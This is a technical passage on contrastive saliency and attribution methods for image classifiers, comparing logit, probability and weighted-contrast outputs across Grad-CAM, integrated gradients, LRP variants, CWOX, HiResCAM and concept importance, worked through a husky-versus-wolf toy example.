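Wang and Wang also support the weighted contrast with a larger test. They changed each pixel value in the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, by at most 0.001 in the direction of each map's signs. Across nine networks, the weighted contrast raised the target's probability and the accuracy more than the logit gradient or either of the other contrasts. This was almost certain to happen, because following the signs of the probability gradient is the most effective way to raise the probability with a small change. The more informative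 result is that a larger rise in the target's logit did not reliably come with a larger rise in its probability or in accuracy.

### Subtracting probabilities does not isolate two classes

The logit difference is better suited than p_husky − p_wolf to comparing husky with wolf alone. The gradient of p_husky − p_wolf is (0.023, 0.449, −0.221), which is positive for body, unlike the gradient of the logit difference.

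The credit comes from cat. Increasing body takes probability from cat and divides it between husky and wolf in proportion to what they already have. Husky has more, so it gains more, and the difference between the two probabilities grows. In general, a feature that raises the target's and the foil's logits at the same rate g contributes

(p_t − p_f)(g − the probability-weighted average rate over all classes)

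This is zero only if the two probabilities are equal or the feature has no effect on either of them.

Taking logs before subtracting removes the problem, because log p_t − log p_f is the logit difference. Another option is the target's share of the pair's combined probability, p_t/(p_t + p_f), which Wang and Wang used to score their blurring experiments. This share is the sigmoid of the logit difference, so its gradient points in the same direction as the logit difference's gradient, but it shrinks when one class is much more probable than the other.

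### Ways to choose a foil

When the person asking has not named a foil, the usual substitute is the runner-up, the class with the second-highest score. Finding it requires no information beyond the prediction. But the runner-up may be uninteresting if the network is very confident, and in a picture with several objects it may be the label of a different object.

After an error, the true class is usually a better foil. Cai shows a tiger shark that ResNet-18 labelled a hammerhead. The heat map for hammerhead highlighted the shark's tail instead of its whole body, and Cai suggests that the tail's resemblance to a hammerhead's caused the mistake. A contrast with tiger shark would test this, because if the tail raises both logits equally, it cannot explain why the network chose hammerhead, even if it is bright on the hammerhead map. This foil is available only when someone knows the correct label,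 so it suits debugging better than everyday use.

Another option is to use past predictions to find the classes that the network most often confuses with the target. The foil is then the same for every image of a class, which makes their maps easier to compare. For a particular image, however, the classes chosen this way may not be likely alternatives.

*Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces CWOX, a method that combines past confusions with the current prediction. In its example, a picture of several musical instruments, the network's leading classes were cello (0.839), acoustic guitar (0.081), banjo (0.036), violin (0.021) and electric guitar (0.008). Cello and violin were competing labels for one object, and the other three competed for another. In a weighted contrast for cello, acoustic guitar would receive half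 of the foil weight and violin only 13%, so the map would mostly separate the two objects and show little about why the network preferred cello to violin.

CWOX avoids this by comparing groups of classes before it compares the classes within each group:

1. Before explaining anything, it runs the classifier on a set of images, typically the training set, and lists the top classes for each. A clustering method designed for words that occur together in documents then arranges the classes in a tree, with classes that often appear in the same list close together.
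2. For a new image, it takes the top classes and uses the tree to divide them into confusion clusters, such as {cello, violin} and {acoustic guitar, banjo, electric guitar}.
3. It computes a map for each cluster and subtracts the map for all the other clusters together, keeping only positive values. This locates the evidence for the cluster.
4. Within that region, it subtracts from each class's map the map for the rest of its cluster, again keeping only positive values.

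The logit of a cluster of classes is log Σ exp(y_s), where y_s is the logit of class s and the sum runs over the cluster's members. Its gradient is the softmax-weighted average of the members' logit gradients. If the base map is linear in the gradient, subtracting the map for the rest of the cluster from the map for one member gives a weighted contrast in which only the other members are foils.

In the three-class example, the natural clusters are {husky, wolf} and {cat}. The contrast between the clusters is (2, 0.122, 0.189), so body is the main reason for a canine label. The contrast within the first cluster is (0, 1, −0.5), so blue eyes are the reason for husky rather than wolf. The ordinary weighted contrast, (0.238, 0.940, −0.440), mixes these two contrasts. CWOX would drop the −0.5 for snow from the husky map and show snow as positive evidence on the wolf map.

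The clusters reflect the network's behavior rather than the categories in WordNet, the lexical database behind ImageNet's class hierarchy. Screwdriver and syringe are close together in Xie and colleagues' tree because they look alike, although they are far apart in WordNet. Computer keyboard and mouse also form a cluster, but because they often appear in the same photograph. They are not competing labels for one object, so Xie and colleagues have to treat them as parts of a composite object to make the method fit.

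### Backpropagating a loss towards the foil

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* builds the contrast from a training loss instead of a score. To explain why a network predicted class P rather than class Q, it computes the loss as if Q were the correct label and backpropagates it to the last convolutional layer, where it supplies the weights for Grad-CAM. For classifiers, the loss is cross-entropy, which is −log p_Q when Q is the label. Its gradient is

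Σ p_s∇y_s − ∇y_Q, with s running over all classes

The predicted class, P, has no special role in this formula. The gradient is the negative of the weighted contrast for Q, multiplied by 1 − p_Q, so it compares Q with all the other classes. P matters only to the extent that it dominates the weighted average of their gradients. As p_P approaches 1, that average approaches ∇y_P and the full gradient approaches ∇y_P − ∇y_Q, the gradient of the logit difference.

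| Case | Gradient of the loss | Gradient of the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Why husky rather than wolf, husky probability 0.592 | (−0.097, 0.617, −0.320) | (0, 1, −0.5) |
| Why husky rather than wolf, husky probability 0.9999 | (−0.00002, 0.9999, −0.49996) | (0, 1, −0.5) |
| Why husky rather than cat, husky probability 0.592 | (1.903, 0.117, 0.180) | (2, 0.5, 0) |

With the less confident prediction, the loss gives snow a positive value in the comparison with cat, although snow has no weight in the husky or cat logit. The value comes from the wolf class. Using the logit difference would avoid this and take no more work.

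If Q is the predicted class, the loss is the ordinary training loss, and positive values mark features that weaken the prediction. For husky, the gradient is (−0.097, −0.383, 0.180), so only snow has a positive value. In the paper's example, a picture of a bullmastiff and a cat, this version highlights the cat.

The paper also computes the contrast between bullmastiff and each of the other 999 ImageNet classes, and most of the maps are the same. They highlight the dog's face whether the foil is a golf ball or a minibus. The highlight moves to the snout only when the foil is a similar breed, such as boxer. This is unsurprising because the average Σ p_s∇y_s is the same for every foil. If an unrelated class's logit hardly responds to the dog's features, subtracting its gradient changes little, and the result for a confident prediction is close to the plain logit map.

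The authors apply the same idea to a network that rates image quality from 0 to 1, using squared error, (P − Q)², as the loss. The gradient is 2(P − Q)∇P, so for any one score, changing Q can only rescale the same map or reverse its sign, which does not provide a new contrast. They report that a picture of a lighthouse with a score of 0.58 produced different highlights for "rather than 0.75" and "rather than 1", with the latter also covering a cliff and parts of the sky. The network rates an image patch by patch, and the maps were not normalised, so a larger gap between P and Q could make more patches visible without revealing different evidence.

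### The dispute over logits and probabilities

The preference for logits goes back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, which popularised gradient maps for image classifiers. To generate images that showed what a network had learned about a class, they started from a blank image and repeatedly adjusted it to raise the class's score, with a penalty on large pixel values. They used the logit as the score because a class's probability can also be raised by lowering the scores of other classes. When they tried probabilities, the images were less distinct. They also used the logit for their maps of existing photographs, without giving a separate argument.

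The husky example illustrates their concern. Removing the snow raises the husky probability from 0.592 to 0.690, while the husky logit stays at 3. This doesn't help someone draw a typical husky, but it does help explain why the network was unsure between husky and wolf. Against the case for logits, Wang and Wang argue that a higher logit does not by itself decide the classification, which depends on how each class's logit compares with the others. Simonyan and colleagues' reason is a good one for generating images of a class, but it does not apply to explaining a decision.

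Lerma and Lucas also argue for differentiating the probability because of how classifiers are trained. The training loss compares probabilities with the correct label, and even loss functions that take logits as input apply softmax internally. The gradient of the true class's probability captures a feature's whole effect on the loss, while the gradient of its logit captures only part of it.

Wang and Wang concede that logit maps locate objects better than contrastive maps do. A husky's body is most of the animal, and a contrast with wolf removes it from the map. A test that measures how much of the object a map covers will therefore favour the logit, even if the contrast explains the decision better.

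This advantage can disappear when the picture contains more than one object. In Cai's example, a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer, the logit map for tiger cat also highlighted the dog. The probability map did not, because it subtracted the boxer's map. Contrast removes parts that the classes share. This hurts localisation when those parts belong to the target object, but helps when they belong to another one.

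Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared the outputs on networks trained to predict a chosen class whenever an image contained a particular trigger pattern. A good explanation of that prediction therefore had to find the trigger. They then replaced each method's highest-ranked pixels with pixels from the clean image and checked whether the network still predicted the chosen class.

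The best output depended on the method. Grad-CAM and a related heat-map method worked better with probabilities, methods that add up gradients along a path worked better with logits, and results for simpler gradient methods varied. Both the path methods and the simpler gradient methods located the trigger better with logits. The result for path methods conflicts with Lerma and Lucas's recommendation to use probabilities for them. However, a trigger supports only one class, so the benchmark provides little evidence about features that several classes share, where logits and contrasts differ most.

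The gap between the outputs was smaller on datasets with more classes. Yang and colleagues attribute this to softmax spreading probability more evenly when there are more classes, but a classifier can still make confident predictions with many classes, as in Cai's axolotl example with 1,000. The datasets also differed in image size, which could have contributed.

They also tested Wang and Wang's contrastive output. With the path methods, it roughly matched the better of the two standard outputs, but with Grad-CAM it did not. The Grad-CAM result is puzzling because the weighted contrast gives only a rescaled version of the probability map there, so it should rank the pixels identically. The cause is more likely a difference in implementation than the contrast itself.

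### Checking what the code differentiates

Users can easily explain the wrong output by accident. Wang and Wang point out that PyTorch classifiers usually end without a softmax, so tools such as Captum and TorchRay explain logits by default. Path methods designed for probabilities then run on logits without any warning. Conversely, Lerma and Lucas found Grad-CAM code that uses probabilities, although the original method uses logits.

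Running the model on a few inputs is enough to tell what kind of output it returns. If the outputs for each input are all between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, they are probabilities. If they are all negative or zero and their exponentials add up to 1, they are log-probabilities. Otherwise they are probably logits, or separate yes-or-no scores for each class.

Subtracting two logits or two log-probabilities gives the logit difference, but subtracting two probabilities gives a result that also depends on the other classes' logits. It is also a common mistake to apply softmax to outputs that are already probabilities. In the husky example, this would turn 0.592, 0.359 and 0.049 into 0.421, 0.334 and 0.245, which makes cat look like a serious competitor.

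The weighted contrast is easy to implement incorrectly because its formula treats the shares α_s as constants, although they depend on the input. If a programmer computes y_t − Σ α_s y_s and differentiates the whole expression automatically, the result for husky is (−0.182, 1.045, −0.545), and body appears to count against husky. The programmer can get the right gradient either by freezing the shares before differentiating or by differentiating the log-odds, y_t − log Σ exp(y_s), where the sum is over the other classes. Computing the log-odds from the logits in this way also avoids the rounding error that occurs when 1 − p_t is too small for the computer to represent.

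Finally, the displayed map has to keep the sign of each value. Simonyan and colleagues displayed only the size of each derivative, and Yang and colleagues found that taking absolute values improved the results of the simpler gradient methods. With a logit difference, taking absolute values would produce the same picture for "why husky rather than wolf" and "why wolf rather than husky".

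## Attributing the difference between classes to inputs and concepts

In the running example, the husky logit exceeds the wolf logit by 0.5, and an attribution method relates this difference to body, blue eyes and snow. Most methods agree when the logits are simple weighted sums, but they give different results in deep networks. For some methods, subtracting one class's attribution map from the other's is no longer the same there as attributing the logit difference directly.

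### Gradient and input times gradient

The plain gradient is the least work to compute. A forward pass computes the logits, a line of code combines them into the chosen output, and a backward pass returns the derivative of that output with respect to each input feature. For a photograph, this gives one number for each color channel of each pixel.

Input times gradient multiplies each derivative by the feature's value to estimate how much the feature contributes at that value. If the husky stood on grass, snow would receive an attribution of 0, although the gradient of the logit difference with respect to snow would still be −0.5.

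### Subtracting before or after the backward pass

To attribute the difference between two classes, one can compute a map for each class and subtract the maps, or subtract the outputs and compute one map. The results are the same if the method is linear in the gradient, meaning that the map for an output F is L(∇F), where L is a linear operation that may depend on the input but not on F. For the plain gradient, L is the identity. For input times gradient, L multiplies each entry of the gradient by the value of the corresponding feature.

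Let A(F) be the map for output F. The gradient of p_t is a sum of logit gradients, each multiplied by an entry of the softmax Jacobian, so

A(p_t) = Σ (∂p_t/∂y_s) A(y_s) = p_t(1 − p_t)(A(y_t) − Σ α_s A(y_s))

The first sum runs over all classes and the second over the foils. Explaining the probability therefore gives the weighted contrast of the single-class maps, up to a positive scale factor. Wang and Wang also prove that, with a linear rule, subtracting at any layer gives the same result.

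Taking absolute values breaks this equivalence. Suppose we subtract a quarter of the snow feature from every logit in the example, which leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Husky's weight on snow becomes −0.25 and wolf's becomes 0.25. The difference between the weights is still −0.5, but the difference between their absolute values is 0, so snow disappears from the comparison.

Rectification, which replaces negative values with zero, causes a similar error when applied before the subtraction. Here it would give 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, half the correct value. Rectifying after the subtraction avoids the error but removes all the evidence for the foil. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, discards negative signals at every layer during the backward pass, so its rectification cannot be postponed until after the subtraction.

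### Integrated gradients

A gradient can be zero for a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient and input times gradient are both 0, although x is the only reason the output is 1.

Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image:

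IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × the average of ∂F/∂x_i along the straight line from x′ to x

The computation has four steps:

1. Choose a baseline.
2. Create a series of inputs at equal intervals between the baseline and the actual input.
3. Compute the gradient of the output at each of them and average the gradients.
4. Multiply each entry of the average by the feature's change from the baseline.

For the flat function, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in x gives x an attribution of 1.

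In general, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness that can be used to check the computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, but a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

Integrated gradients are also linear in the output, so the map for a logit difference is the difference between the two logits' maps. From a baseline of zero, the map for husky against wolf is (0, 1, −0.5), the same as input times gradient. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves more generally that if a smooth model's attributions satisfy completeness, linearity and a condition called sensitivity, they equal input times gradient plus a remainder, which is zero if the model is linear.

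*Beyond Attention* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a transformer that classifies people's microbiomes as healthy or as showing inflammatory bowel disease. It explains the disease logit minus the healthy logit, so positive values support disease and negative values support health. It computes separate attributions for which species are present and how abundant they are.

Choosing the baseline takes as much care as choosing the output. If we add 9 to the husky logit, husky leads wolf by 9.5, but the attributions still add up to 0.5 because husky already leads by 9 at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is close to zero. For a logit difference, that means an input for which the two logits are about equal. A black baseline also gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, whichever classes we compare.

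*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which deals with microscope slides of tissue, uses a similar name for a different method. The method contrasts an input with a baseline and has no target or foil. It integrates the gradient of the squared distance between the logits at each point on the path and the baseline's logits. For the husky picture and a zero baseline, it gives (11, 3.25, 1.25), so body has the largest attribution and snow's is positive.

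### Whether the equivalence extends to integrated gradients

Wang and Wang claim that, with integrated gradients, explaining the probability also gives the weighted contrast. They rely on a result from *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) that integrated gradients reduce to input times gradient for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying the input by any positive number multiplies the output by the same number. A network built from ReLUs, units that output max(0, z) for an input z, is homogeneous if its layers have no bias terms, the constants that most networks add in each layer. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight line from zero to the input, and the gradient of a homogeneous function is constant along that line, so averaging doesn't change it.

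This result covers logits but not probabilities, because a homogeneous function must equal 0 when its input is 0. At that input, the logits are all 0 and softmax gives each of K classes a probability of 1/K. Hesse and colleagues treat softmax as part of the training loss and take a logit as the output.

The three-class example meets their condition, because its logits are weighted sums without constants. Any failure of the equivalence must therefore come from softmax. The table shows the gradient of the husky probability as all three features rise together from 0 to 1:

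| Point on the path | Probability of cat | Body | Blue eyes | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, all features 0 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.167 | −0.056 |
| Halfway, all features 0.5 | 0.139 | 0.134 | 0.216 | −0.091 |
| Input, all features 1 | 0.049 | 0.058 | 0.227 | −0.106 |
| Average over the whole path | | 0.137 | 0.210 | −0.088 |

Each feature changes by 1, so the averages are the integrated gradients. They add up to 0.259, the rise in the husky probability from 1/3 to 0.592. Body's attribution is 65% of that of blue eyes, compared with 25% in the gradient at the input. The percentage is higher because body separates husky from cat, and cat has a substantial probability near the baseline.

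The equivalence fails because the foils' weights change along the path. At the baseline, wolf and cat have equal weights, and the gradient of the log-odds is the mean contrast, (1, 0.75, −0.25). At the input, it is the weighted contrast, (0.238, 0.940, −0.440). Integrated gradients combine gradients from the whole path, and no rescaling of the result, (0.137, 0.210, −0.088), produces the weighted contrast. Applying integrated gradients to the log-odds gives (0.566, 0.858, −0.358), which is not a multiple of the weighted contrast either.

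With only two classes, the claim holds for a homogeneous network. The single foil always has a weight of 1, so only the scale factor changes along the path. Without the cat class, the integrated gradients of the husky probability are (0, 0.245, −0.122), a multiple of the map for the logit difference. With more classes, a programmer can still obtain the weighted contrast from one run by computing the foils' weights at the input and keeping them fixed along the path.

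The map for p_husky correctly shows why the probability rose from 1/3, and body contributed to that rise by ruling out cat. But the logit difference is the better output for explaining why the classifier chose husky over wolf.

Most networks also have bias terms, so integrated gradients and input times gradient will generally produce different maps even for the logits. Wang and Wang's argument is therefore weaker in practice than it looks, although their result for the two simpler methods is unaffected.

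### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, passes a score backwards through the network by fixed rules. It assigns the target's logit to the target's output unit as its relevance and gives the other output units zero. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed into it. A common version, the z⁺ rule, counts only positive weights:

R_i = Σ_j R_j × a_i w⁺_ij / (the sum of a_k w⁺_kj over all units k that feed into j)

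Here a_i is the activation of unit i, R_j is the relevance of unit j in the next layer, and w⁺_ij is the weight between them if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The fractions for each unit j add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. At the pixels, LRP typically uses a variant that accounts for the lowest and highest values a pixel can have.

Wang and Wang treat LRP as equivalent to input times gradient in ReLU networks. This is true of the basic rule, which uses both positive and negative weights, but not of the z⁺ rule. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function, because its rules depend on how the network computes it.

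LRP has a more direct problem with contrast, because its maps can be almost identical for different classes. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, found this in three image classifiers when they computed maps for each picture's top three classes and for a set of ten randomly chosen classes. They attributed this to the ReLUs and pooling layers, which allow the same units to receive relevance whatever the class.

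*When Explanations Lie* (2019) rejects that diagnosis and traces the problem to the modified backward rules. At each layer, the z⁺ rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Over many layers, the product of these matrices approaches a matrix that turns any starting relevance into the same pattern, so the choice of class affects little more than the total relevance. Ordinary gradients use the original weights with their signs and do not converge this way.

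### Two contrastive versions of LRP

Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive LRP (CLRP), which assigns the target class positive relevance equal to its logit and divides an equal amount of negative relevance evenly among the other classes. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019) introduced softmax-gradient LRP (SGLRP), which starts with the derivatives of the target's probability with respect to the logits. The target receives p_t(1 − p_t) and each foil s receives −p_t p_s, so more probable foils receive more negative relevance.

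In both methods, the starting relevance adds up to zero. If nearly all of a single-class map is a pattern common to every class, that pattern cancels and leaves the part that depends on the class. The subtraction can therefore work even when the original maps look identical. Both methods then replace negative values in the final map with zero.

The three-class example has no negative weights, so the z⁺ rule is easy to apply. It gives two thirds of husky's relevance to body and one third to blue eyes. Body receives 80% of wolf's relevance and snow 20%, and all of cat's goes to blue eyes. The table shows the maps before the final rectification:

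| Method | Starting relevance (husky, wolf, cat) | Body | Blue eyes | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 3, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| CLRP | 3, −1.5, −1.5 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| SGLRP | 0.241, −0.213, −0.029 | −0.009 | 0.052 | −0.043 |
| Weighted contrast of the LRP maps | 3, −2.202, −0.060 | 0.238 | 0.940 | −0.440 |

CLRP attributes husky's lead to body alone. It assigns cat as much negative relevance as wolf, and all of cat's share goes to blue eyes, the feature that separates husky from wolf. Wang and Wang object to this equal weighting and classify CLRP as a mean contrast. Strictly speaking, CLRP gives each foil a share of the target's score, whereas a mean contrast uses the foil's own score and gives blue eyes a positive value. Iwana and colleagues raise the same objection with a toy network in which penalties from two foils cancel the relevance of the most important unit.

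Wang and Wang object that there is too little justification for SGLRP's use of the softmax gradient as the starting relevance. This choice causes a problem in the example, where body adds 2 points to both the husky and wolf logits and so should cancel between them. LRP distributes relevance by each feature's percentage of the logit, and body makes up 80% of the wolf logit but only 67% of the husky logit. Body therefore receives slightly negative relevance, even though it raises the husky probability.

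SGLRP is also not shift-invariant. Adding 3 times the snow feature to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes SGLRP's value for body from −0.009 to 0.003. Multiplying each class's starting relevance by that class's logit would fix both problems in this example. The result would match the last row of the table, apart from the usual scale factor.

Gu and colleagues also tried a second version of CLRP that subtracts a map made with the target's own last-layer weights negated. It compares the positive and negative evidence for one class, so it is not a contrast between classes. In a picture that a network labelled a toyshop, this version showed that some units in a hidden layer responded mainly to a toy lion, others to a gorilla and others to a panda, while LRP gave nearly the same map for each unit.

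The experiments offer modest support for CLRP. In pictures of zebras and elephants, LRP highlighted both animals for either class, while CLRP highlighted the right one. Gu and colleagues then covered the small patch around each map's highest point and measured how far the true class's activation fell. On AlexNet, the average fall was 0.209 with CLRP and 0.162 with LRP. The gap was smaller on the larger network VGG16, at 0.384 and 0.371. Guided backpropagation scored higher than both on VGG16, at 0.448, although Gu and colleagues consider its maps insensitive to the class. A method can evidently score well on this test by finding the main object. Gu and colleagues concede that CLRP's maps for similar classes remain similar, which is a serious limit for a method meant to explain why a network chose one class over a close competitor.

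Iwana and colleagues used a better test of contrast. In each of 50,000 images, they covered the highest point of the map for the second most probable class. With LRP, this raised that class's probability, which suggests that the point usually lay on the most probable class's object. Covering the point chosen by SGLRP lowered the probability more than with any other method they tried, for patches from 1 to 9 pixels wide. When they targeted the true class instead, Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, did slightly better than SGLRP for patches at least 5 pixels wide.

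These results show that SGLRP can separate objects in a picture, but they provide much less evidence about whether it can separate two breeds of dog. SGLRP worked poorly when the target filled the image or was only a minor part of it, such as the sauce on a dessert. Iwana and colleagues attribute this to the competing classes overwhelming the target.

### From pixels to concepts

A map over pixels shows where the evidence is, but viewers have to identify the evidence themselves. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, attribute the logit difference to visual concepts, such as a type of fur or an ear shape, that an algorithm extracts from the network. The algorithm does not name the concepts, so people interpret each one by looking at image crops in which it is strong.

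The method has three steps:

1. Collect the network's internal activations for many images or crops of the target class. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates each set of activations as a sum of a few fixed patterns, the concepts, with coefficients that cannot be negative.
2. For a new image, find the coefficients u_1, …, u_r that best reconstruct its activations from those concepts.
3. Compute the logits from the reconstructed activations, and apply integrated gradients to y_t − y_f with the coefficients as the features. The baseline is zero for every coefficient, so it represents the absence of all the concepts.

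An earlier concept method, CRAFT, measures importance by how much the output varies when the concepts vary. These scores are never negative, so unlike integrated gradients, which can be positive or negative, they cannot show which class a concept favors.

Visser and colleagues extracted ten concepts per class from the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Normally only a linear layer follows this layer, so the gradient is constant along the integration path. Integrated gradients therefore give the same result as multiplying each coefficient by its gradient. The two methods would differ only for concepts from earlier layers.

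They also split each concept's score into its effect on the target's logit, P, and the negative of its effect on the foil's logit, Q. If we treat the features of the husky picture as concepts, the split for husky against wolf is as follows:

| Concept | P | Q | Contrastive importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Blue eyes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Snow | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The split distinguishes a concept that affects neither class from one like body, which strongly supports both. A concept that raised the target's logit and lowered the foil's would have positive values in both columns.

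The main example compares beagle with English foxhound, two similar hounds that the network often confuses. One of the concepts extracted from beagle images had a strongly negative score, so it favored foxhound. Several others raised both logits by similar amounts, so they had little effect on the difference. When beagle was compared with Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with it less often, more of the concepts favored beagle. This suggests that the network confuses beagle with foxhound because fewer beagle concepts distinguish the two, which a ranking of those concepts by ordinary importance would not reveal.

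Visser and colleagues tested the rankings on 202 pairs of classes by removing the two highest-ranked concepts from the activations. This moved the logit difference in the predicted direction more than removing random concepts did. Contrastive importance also outperformed ordinary concept importance, especially in finding the concepts that favored the foil. The larger advantage there is expected, since an ordinary ranking is not designed to identify such concepts.

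Visser and colleagues also tested whether the top concepts affect a specific pair of classes or a broader category. For 12 target classes, they chose foils at increasing distances in ImageNet's class hierarchy. They intervened on the top two concepts and compared the change in the logit difference with the change in a broader contrast, such as all dogs against everything else. Across the target classes, the effect became more specific to the pair as the foil became more distant.

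This supports the method less than it appears to. A distant foil shares little evidence with beagle, so removing almost any dog-like concept will change beagle's lead over it. For beagle against foxhound, where a contrast would be most useful, removing the top concepts also changed the evidence for dogs in general.

The reconstruction from ten concepts is only approximate, so Visser and colleagues advise caution about the exact size of the scores. The ranking and signs held up when they removed concepts from the original activations instead of the reconstructed ones. The concepts also come from the target class alone, so they may not represent a pattern that appears only in foxhounds. Swapping target and foil would then change the list of concepts as well as the signs. Visser and colleagues propose using a dictionary of concepts shared by all classes to make the two directions comparable.

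## Contrastive heat maps from convolutional feature maps

Grad-CAM works directly with the channels, or grids of activations, in a network's last convolutional layer, so it doesn't need the dictionary of concepts that Visser and colleagues must extract before explaining a prediction. In ResNet-50, this layer produces 2,048 channels of 7 by 7 cells from a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Because the cells keep the rough layout of the picture, a method that scores each cell can enlarge the grid of scores into a heat map.

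### How Grad-CAM builds a heat map

Grad-CAM has four steps:

1. Backpropagate the chosen output, usually a logit, to the last convolutional layer. This gives a derivative for every cell of every channel.
2. Average the derivatives over the cells of each channel j. The average, α_j, is the channel's weight.
3. Multiply each channel's grid of activations, A_j, by its weight and add up the grids.
4. Rectify the result by replacing negative values with zero.

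The map is max(0, Σ α_j A_j), where j indexes the channels. Software then usually scales the values to between 0 and 1 and enlarges the map to the size of the photograph.

In the husky picture, suppose that body, blue eyes and snow are three channels with four cells each, for the head, the torso, the ground and the sky. The classifier averages each channel over the four cells before it applies its weights. All three averages equal 1, so the logits are the same as before.

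| Cell | Body | Blue eyes | Snow | Husky map | Wolf map | Husky minus wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Torso | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ground | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each cell has a weight of one quarter in its channel's average, so the channel weights for husky are 0.5, 0.25 and 0, a quarter of the classifier's weights. The head scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.

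The first three steps are linear in the gradient, so the subtraction can come before or after them. The fourth step is not linear.

### What rectification hides

For a single class, rectification keeps the regions that raise the class's score and drops the rest. In a contrast, the negative values are also needed, because they show which regions favor the other class. Rectifying the last column of the table leaves (1, 0, 0, 0), which makes three different cells look the same. The torso supports husky and wolf equally, the ground favors wolf, and the sky has no effect on either. The rectified values also add up to 1, although husky leads by only 0.5. Wang and Wang could not have run their blurring experiment on the seabirds with rectified maps, because they chose the pixels to blur by their negative values.

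With a single foil, the negative values that rectification removes are easy to recover. The rectified map for wolf against husky is (0, 0, 0.5, 0), and subtracting it from the rectified map for husky against wolf restores the signed difference. This works only if the two maps share a scale. If software rescales each map to a maximum of 1, the ground looks as important as the head.

Scaling distorts the result more if it comes before the subtraction. Dividing the husky map by its maximum of 2 gives (1, 0.5, 0, 0), and dividing the wolf map by its maximum of 1 gives (1, 1, 0.5, 0). Their difference is (0, −0.5, −0.5, 0). The head, which contains the only evidence for husky over wolf, is now zero, and the torso appears to count against husky. Subtracting two heat maps that a software package has already scaled can therefore give a wrong answer even when neither map had negative values to remove.

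### HiResCAM and the sum of the map

The husky map in the table adds up to the husky logit, 3, because the example averages each channel before its last layer. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) considers networks that skip the averaging and give every cell of every channel its own weight. Suppose one channel has an activation of 2 at both the head and the torso, and the class's weights are 1 for the head, −1 for the torso and 0 elsewhere. The head adds 2 to the logit and the torso subtracts 2, but Grad-CAM averages the four derivatives to 0 and produces a blank map.

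HiResCAM, the method they propose, omits the averaging. It multiplies each activation by its own derivative and sums the products over the channels, so the map here is (2, −2, 0, 0). When a single linear layer follows the last convolutional layer, the derivatives are that layer's weights, and each product is that activation's contribution to the logit. The map then sums to the logit minus any bias.

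Draelos and Carin modified two standard networks to remove the averaging and compared the methods on photographs of 20 kinds of object. For 16 of the 20, crowd workers more often judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be larger. On one network, Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' true outlines, at 31.8% against 29.1%. The larger highlight outlines the object better, although it includes places that did not raise the score.

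Most users will not see this difference, because ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all average their channels before a final linear layer, and Draelos and Carin prove that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM are identical at the last convolutional layer of such networks. In a network that ends in several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, the two maps differ, but neither has a guarantee. HiResCAM's advantage is therefore provable only for a fairly uncommon design.

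### Pairwise maps and the class probability

A HiResCAM map explains one logit, so any pattern added to the maps of all the classes leaves the probabilities unchanged. Setpal and Liu remove this freedom by subtracting. If H_k is the HiResCAM map for class k, their ContrastiveCAM for class t against class s is

C_ts = H_t − H_s

In a network whose final linear layer has no bias, the cells of C_ts add up to the logit difference y_t − y_s. Dividing the numerator and denominator of softmax by exp(y_t) then expresses the probability entirely in terms of these sums:

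p_t = 1 / Σ exp(−(sum of the cells of C_ts)), with s running over all classes, including t

For the husky picture, the map against wolf adds up to 0.5, the map against cat adds up to 2.5, and the map of husky against itself is zero everywhere. The husky probability is therefore 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5) + exp(−2.5)) = 0.592, which matches the softmax output. No single HiResCAM map can give this result, because a husky logit of 3 is compatible with any husky probability between 0 and 1. If the last layer has biases, as in most pretrained networks, the formula also needs the difference between the two classes' biases.

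The theorem concerns the whole set of pairwise maps. For a network trained on ImageNet, that means 999 maps per class, too many to read. Setpal and Liu also define an aggregated map, the target's map minus the average of all K maps, and use it to measure how much of the heat falls on the background. The aggregated map is shift-invariant, but it does not determine the probability. For husky, it adds up to 1, because the husky logit is 3 and the average logit is 2. Logits of 3, 1.5 and 1.5 would produce the same total but a different husky probability, 0.691.

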